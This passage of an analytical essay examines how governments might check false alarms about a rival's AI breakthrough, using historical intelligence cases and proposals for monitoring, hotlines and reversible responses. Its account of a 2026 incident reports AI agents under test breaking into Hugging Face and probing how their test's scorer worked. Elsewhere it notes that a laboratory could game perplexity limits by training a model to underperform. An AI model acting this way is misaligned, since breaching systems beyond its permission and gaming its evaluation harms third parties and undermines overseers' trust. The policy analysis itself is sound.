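The Allies were wrong about how close Germany was to a bomb, but the commando raid was still a reasonable decision. They were already at war with Germany, so the raid could not start one, and a German bomb might have made them lose. Suppose the raid's harms were 1% as bad as a German bomb, and it had a 50% chance of preventing one. The raid would then have been justified if the probability of Germany otherwise getting a bomb was above 2%, and officials could easily have put it higher than that on the evidence available in early 1943.

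The 50% may be generous, because each attack caused only a limited delay. The loss of heavy water hampered the German reactor work, and the last experiment, at Haigerloch in 1945, still lacked enough uranium and heavy water. But even a working reactor would have been a long way from a bomb. A government that sabotaged a rival's datacentre in peacetime could expect a similarly temporary benefit. The Vemork raid had few added consequences because the countries were already at war, which would not be true of peacetime sabotage.

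### Al-Shifa, 1998

On 20 August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Thirteen days earlier, al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa, killing 224 people. The CIA had a soil sample from near the factory that reportedly contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. It also had reports linking the factory to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader.

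This evidence was weaker than it first appeared. A single sample cannot rule out a mistake in collecting or testing it, and State Department analysts had questioned the case against the factory before the strike. American officials at first said they knew of no medicines made there, although the factory openly supplied a large share of Sudan's medicines. They learned only after the strike that a Saudi businessman, Salah Idris, had bought the factory earlier that year. The United States released his frozen assets in 1999 after he sued. The 9/11 Commission reported that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment, though former officials still defended the decision to strike.

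Sandy Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser, later explained the attack by asking what the government would have said if it had spared the factory and terrorists had then released nerve gas in the New York subway. His argument depends on *V* being very large. The expected cost to the United States also seemed small, because Sudan could do little to retaliate.

Sudan suffered much of the actual harm. The missiles killed a night watchman and destroyed an important source of medicine. Germany's ambassador to Sudan at the time later guessed that tens of thousands of people had died as a result, but he had no count of deaths, and the figure is disputed. Even a much smaller number would have raised *C* considerably if American officials had included it, so a government that considers only its own losses will set its threshold for acting too low.

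Washington also had little reason to hurry the strike on the factory. American missiles hit camps in Afghanistan on the same day because the CIA expected bin Laden to be at one of them, and he could leave at any moment. Taking more soil samples and sending them to a different laboratory would have delayed the factory strike, but the building would still have been there, and there was no public evidence that a shipment of nerve agent was about to leave.

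An AI datacentre is as immovable as a factory, but a laboratory could copy the datacentre's most valuable contents, the weights of a finished model, to another site while foreign officials were still checking the alarm. Officials would therefore have less time than they had at Al-Shifa. If the laboratory had already copied the weights, destroying the building would not remove the model.

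## Checks that could catch a false alarm before a response

Before the strike on Al-Shifa, officials could have sent a second soil sample to a different laboratory. A government facing an AI alarm can similarly look for another kind of evidence, have somebody argue for the innocent explanation, ask the rival, inspect the site, and choose a reversible first response. Two alarms from the 1990s, about a Russian nuclear test and a North Korean tunnel complex, show how long such checks take and how they go wrong.

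### A second kind of evidence

On 16 August 1997 seismometers recorded a small shock near Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons until 1990. Russia had signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996. Two days after the shock, the CIA alerted senior officials that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test, and American diplomats protested in Washington and Moscow. But the shock had come from under the Kara Sea, at least about 100 kilometres from the test site, and was almost certainly an earthquake.

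*U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) describes why the CIA suspected a nuclear test. Satellites had photographed equipment going into the ground at the test site, with cables running to nearby buildings. An analyst called the activity "a dead ringer" for earlier tests. Seismic signals were a good check on the photographs because they are prone to different errors, and in this case they were evidence against a test. About an hour after the shock, computers at a monitoring centre in Virginia had located it at sea and ruled out the test site.

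The check failed because specialists who were already suspicious reinterpreted the signals. They discarded readings from Russian and Swedish stations as poorly calibrated, and decided that the shock had probably occurred at sea but could have come from the test site. The alert misreported this conclusion, placing the shock definitely at the test site and giving the coordinates of an old Russian explosion. Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that the shock had occurred offshore, but the CIA's committee did not formally correct its report until early September.

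The computers in Virginia used only seismic signals, so the photographs could not influence their result. An intelligence agency could copy this by having analysts estimate a datacentre's power use before they read an informant's report about it. The check would take days at most. It would catch faulty sensors, invented stories and wishful interpretations, but not a rival that faked both kinds of evidence.

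Several signals can also coincide by chance. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, computer failures hit Microsoft, the US air traffic network, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. Suppose the press closely follows 300 large organisations, and each has a serious failure every two years on average. Even if the failures were unrelated, about three years in four would include a calendar week with seven or more.

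Some of the failures may still have had an innocent common cause. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's on urgent repairs to PHP, a programming language in which AI had helped find security flaws. Many organisations were making such repairs at the time. There was no single large attack, but an unidentified intruder had separately broken into an unclassified CIA system that handles publicly available information.

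### Arguing the innocent explanation

An analyst assigned to defend the innocent explanation in August 1997 could have started by estimating how likely the coincidence was. The planned global network of test sensors was expected to sort through roughly 20,000 seismic disturbances a year, or about 55 a day, so a few would inevitably occur near a test site at an awkward moment. Within a month, on 12 September, an earthquake struck directly under the American test site in Nevada, where the United States had carried out permitted weapons experiments that summer. A Russian analyst who reasoned as the CIA had could have accused Washington of cheating.

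The next step would have been to look for traces that only an earthquake would leave. Richards and Kim (1997), two seismologists at Columbia University, found several. A smaller shock had followed about four hours later, as often happens after earthquakes. At a station in Finland, the gap between the fast and slow seismic waves was about eight seconds longer than for an explosion at the test site, so the waves had started farther away. Some of this evidence took time to collect because the nearest station in the official network was out of service that day. Richards and Kim warn that governments may have to decide quickly, days or weeks before the best data arrive.

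The CIA's director could not settle the question within his agency, so he asked four outside experts to review it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime*. On 4 November, 80 days after the shock, the CIA (1997) announced that the shock was "almost certainly" not nuclear, but that experts could not be certain whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. One of the four, the seismologist Eugene Herrin, had already told Smith, "It's an earthquake." The group's verdict was more cautious, so officials who preferred to remain suspicious could do so.

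North Korea's tunnels near the village of Kumchang-ri show that an innocent explanation can be right without settling the question. In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had found a huge underground complex there, which they believed was meant to revive the country's frozen nuclear weapons programme. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the site raised suspicion because its builders had also built North Korea's main nuclear complex, the hole was big enough for a reactor, and nearby dams and pipes could have supplied cooling water.

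Within a week, experts at the Defense Intelligence Agency had tentatively concluded that the tunnels might have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, according to a source quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August 1998* (1998). Quinones, in *North Korea's 'New' Nuclear Site*, similarly argued from his own visits that North Korea puts all sorts of things underground, so Washington should ask to see the site before drawing conclusions. But nobody could prove what the tunnels were for without going inside. That October, a South Korean opposition politician claimed that North Korea would soon be able to make enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

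Assigning someone to argue that the evidence has an innocent explanation takes a few days and catches alarms that depend on a coincidence or an overlooked explanation. It works badly if colleagues treat the job as a formality. A clever critic can also explain away a real breakthrough, so the critic should have to name evidence that would prove the innocent explanation wrong.

### Asking the rival

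The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test* (1997) reports that on 28 August 1997, Russia's atomic energy minister called the shock an ordinary earthquake in the Kara Sea. He was right, but his denial of a nuclear test was weak evidence by itself, like the Iraqi ambassador's denial in 2003. The location he gave was more useful because seismologists could check it and had already found it themselves.

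North Korea's answers were worse, although it was hiding no reactor. According to NTI, its officials first said the tunnels were for storing food, and also said the site served national security. Catching a rival in an evasion or a lie therefore doesn't show that the alarm is true.

A question can also reveal how much the government asking it has seen, as India learned from the American ambassador's photographs in 1995. And the rival may not know the answer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI system, but did not know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the alert that led to the discovery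 came on 19 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Suppose the victim had been a Chinese company and Beijing had asked Washington about the attack on 16 July. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using an improvised message board in late May, but the managers handling security problems in early July did not understand its significance. So American officials could have checked with OpenAI and honestly denied any involvement. Beijing might then have treated the later admission as proof that they had lied.

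Establishing what the agents had been trying to do took longer. OpenAI first said they had gone to Hugging Face for answers to their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that they seemed mainly interested in how the test's automatic scorer worked. Three investigators had spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts to examine, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. A foreign government would have had none of this material unless OpenAI or Washington had shared it.

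The United States and China are setting up a channel for such questions. CNAS reports that their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to arrange further talks. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with the next round due by November, and to create a line for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

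The two governments also describe the line differently. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as calling it a channel for "SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. The Chinese version uses "AI incidents". A message about a super intelligence incident might concern a faulty chatbot, but an interpreter in Beijing could take it to mean that the United States had built a superintelligence and lost control of it.

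A working hotline between the two governments could deliver a question in minutes, but an answer might take days. The answer would be most useful if it included something the other side could check. The hotline would be better for clearing up accidents than for settling whether a laboratory had made a breakthrough, because a government would have strong reasons to deny one.

### Inspecting the site

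The United States eventually inspected Kumchang-ri. The agreement took four rounds of talks, during which North Korea reportedly demanded $300 million for access, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. American officials refused to pay but offered help with growing potatoes, and said that food aid was a separate humanitarian matter. NTI notes that North Korea later received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million.

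Fourteen Americans entered the complex on 20 May 1999, nine months after the newspaper report. The US State Department's *Report on the US Visit to the Site at Kumchang-ni* (1999) describes how they spent two days crossing the tunnels on routes they chose, measuring and filming. Most of the tunnels were bare rock, and nobody seemed to have ever installed equipment there. The technical review found the space unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. A second team found the site unchanged a year later.

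This disproved the claim that North Korea was operating or equipping a nuclear plant there, but the inspectors could not tell whether the builders intended the tunnels for one. A State Department spokesman conceded that the site was at too early a stage to expect any equipment, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). The FAS's *Kumchangni* adds that, with substantial changes, the site could still have housed a plutonium extraction plant later.

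Inspectors at an AI site could find out within hours whether a building was an empty shell, a cryptocurrency mine or a hall full of AI chips. Finding out what the chips had been used for would be much harder. A reactor leaves radioactive traces and heavy equipment leaves marks on a floor, but an AI project stopped the night before an inspection might leave only computer records, which its owner could edit. Nine months of negotiation would give a guilty laboratory plenty of time to edit those records and copy its model elsewhere.

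### Monitoring agreed in advance

Governments could avoid some of these delays by agreeing on monitoring before any alarm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out how this might work for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Each side would declare how it was using its large computing sites. Monitors would then have to confirm that the declarations were true and that no large site was missing from them.

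The paper describes six ways of doing this. Three rely on hardware: security features that record a chip's work, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The methods using people could start soonest. A determined state could probably evade the hardware methods until engineers had done much more research.

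The methods are meant to be largely independent. If each missed 30% of violations and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss the same violation less than 0.1% of the time, and the three that rely on people would all miss it 2.7% of the time. But a state that staffed a secret project only with loyal people could defeat all three, and the share of violations they all miss could approach 30%.

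More monitoring also means more false alarms. If each of the six methods wrongly reported a violation in 2% of months, at least one would do so in about 11% of months. The agreement would need a procedure for handling these reports so that false alarms don't cause the crises the monitoring is meant to prevent.

Someone also has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven inspections a year. Moscow offered three. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept and how much spying it feared from inspectors, rather than a scientific calculation. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed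 that year left out underground tests.

AI analysts can estimate how often a monitoring system would miss a large project or report an innocent one, but they cannot tell a president whether missing one project in 20 is tolerable. Daley expects opponents of any agreement to exploit this by presenting every imaginable way of cheating as proof that monitoring is useless. He also describes a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and the doubt leads the other side to demand more access. Better AI tools could make this cycle worse, because an inspector could use them to work out a laboratory's secrets from harmless-looking records.

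A limit on compute would also age as developers found ways to do more with fewer chips. OpenAI has suggested measuring the models themselves. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is calculated from the loss that Pachocki published:

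perplexity = e^loss

Here the loss is the average per token, in nats. A perplexity of 10 means the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later with his company's figures and an offer to cooperate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A laboratory close to the limit could, for example, submit an older model for testing, or train a new one to do slightly worse on the agreed text. Kaplan also expected a limit to push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which improves models in ways that perplexity does not measure.

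His objection matters for false alarms because the figures would be least convincing when a government most needed them. If Washington suspected a Chinese breakthrough, a reassuring perplexity score from the laboratory would prove little unless inspectors knew they had tested its best model. Shared scores could still help in calmer times by giving both governments a record of ordinary progress to compare with any sudden change.

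### A first response that can be reversed

If officials are still in doubt after the checks, they can limit the harm of being wrong by responding without accusing anyone. Hugging Face dealt with an intruder and reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible. Because it had accused nobody, it had nothing to retract when the break-in turned out to have come from an American company's test.

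Congress did something similar over Kumchang-ri. Under a 1994 agreement that had frozen North Korea's nuclear programme, the United States was supplying the country with fuel oil. Congress approved $35 million for more oil but withheld the money until the end of March 1999, and required the president to certify first that North Korea was doing no forbidden nuclear work. This put pressure on North Korea without destroying anything, and the United States could resume payment once it was satisfied.

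A government worried about an AI breakthrough could start by protecting its own laboratories' models, assigning more analysts, and delaying chip exports. American bomber crews took a similar precaution in June 1980, when they started their engines but stayed on the ground. These measures give the other checks time to catch errors, but do not catch errors themselves. Most can begin within days.

Reversible measures fail if nobody reverses them. The 1997 protest to Moscow would have been easy to withdraw, but two months later Richards complained that there had been "no effort to retract it". An official at the National Security Council still said the shock was more likely than not an explosion. Governments could reduce this danger by giving each measure an expiry date, so that officials need new evidence to renew it.

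Some measures are also harder to reverse than they look. A laboratory denied chips for six months cannot recover the lost time. Planting software in a rival's datacentre to allow later sabotage does no immediate damage, but a rival that finds the software may reasonably assume that an attack has begun.

### Whether there is time to check

One objection is that checks use up the time they are meant to protect. If a rival's AI could become unstoppable within six months, an inspection like the one at Kumchang-ri would come too late. Daley makes the same point about monitoring, which gives no warning if it discovers a forbidden project only after the laboratory has trained and copied its model.

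The record supports part of this objection.

| Case | Time until strong evidence was available | Time until a fuller finding |
|---|---|---|
| Novaya Zemlya, from the shock | About an hour, for the location | 80 days, for the outside experts' verdict |
| Kumchang-ri, from the newspaper report | Nine months, for the inspection | Ten months, for the technical report |
| Hugging Face, from the start of the break-in on 11 July | Nine days, for OpenAI's link to its own agents | 46 days, for METR's findings on motive |

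Much of the delay in the two older cases came from officials' suspicion, mistakes and bargaining rather than from collecting evidence. The location of the 1997 shock was available almost at once, and the visit to the tunnels took three days. Better preparation could reduce such delays, but the delay after the Hugging Face break-in is harder to shorten, because the investigators had cooperation and still needed weeks. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

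The invented rates in this example illustrate what each check might contribute. Of 100 alarms, 15 are real, as with the warning system in the earlier examples. A second kind of evidence rules out half of the 85 false alarms, asking the rival rules out a third of those left, and an inspection rules out nine-tenths of the rest. Each check also wrongly dismisses 5% of the real alarms that reach it.

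| Checks completed | Real alarms left | False alarms left | Chance that a remaining alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 85 | 15% |
| Second kind of evidence | 14.3 | 42.5 | 25% |
| Question to the rival | 13.5 | 28.3 | 32% |
| Inspection | 12.9 | 2.8 | 82% |

The quick checks remove two-thirds of the false alarms within weeks but also dismiss one or two real ones. That trade-off is worthwhile unless the rival's project is likely to become unstoppable in that time. After these checks, a remaining alarm has a 32% probability of being real, slightly below the 33% that would justify sabotage in the earlier example, where action cost 10 and worked three times in ten. Only the inspection makes a large difference to the remaining alarms, and it is the check most likely to come too late.

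The objection is therefore strongest against inspections that a government tries to arrange after the alarm. If the two sides had already agreed on who could enter which buildings, and with how much notice, an inspection might take a week or two instead of nine months. A rival could still stall, so the agreement would need a deadline. A missed deadline should raise suspicion only moderately, since North Korea spent months bargaining over access to tunnels that turned out to be empty.
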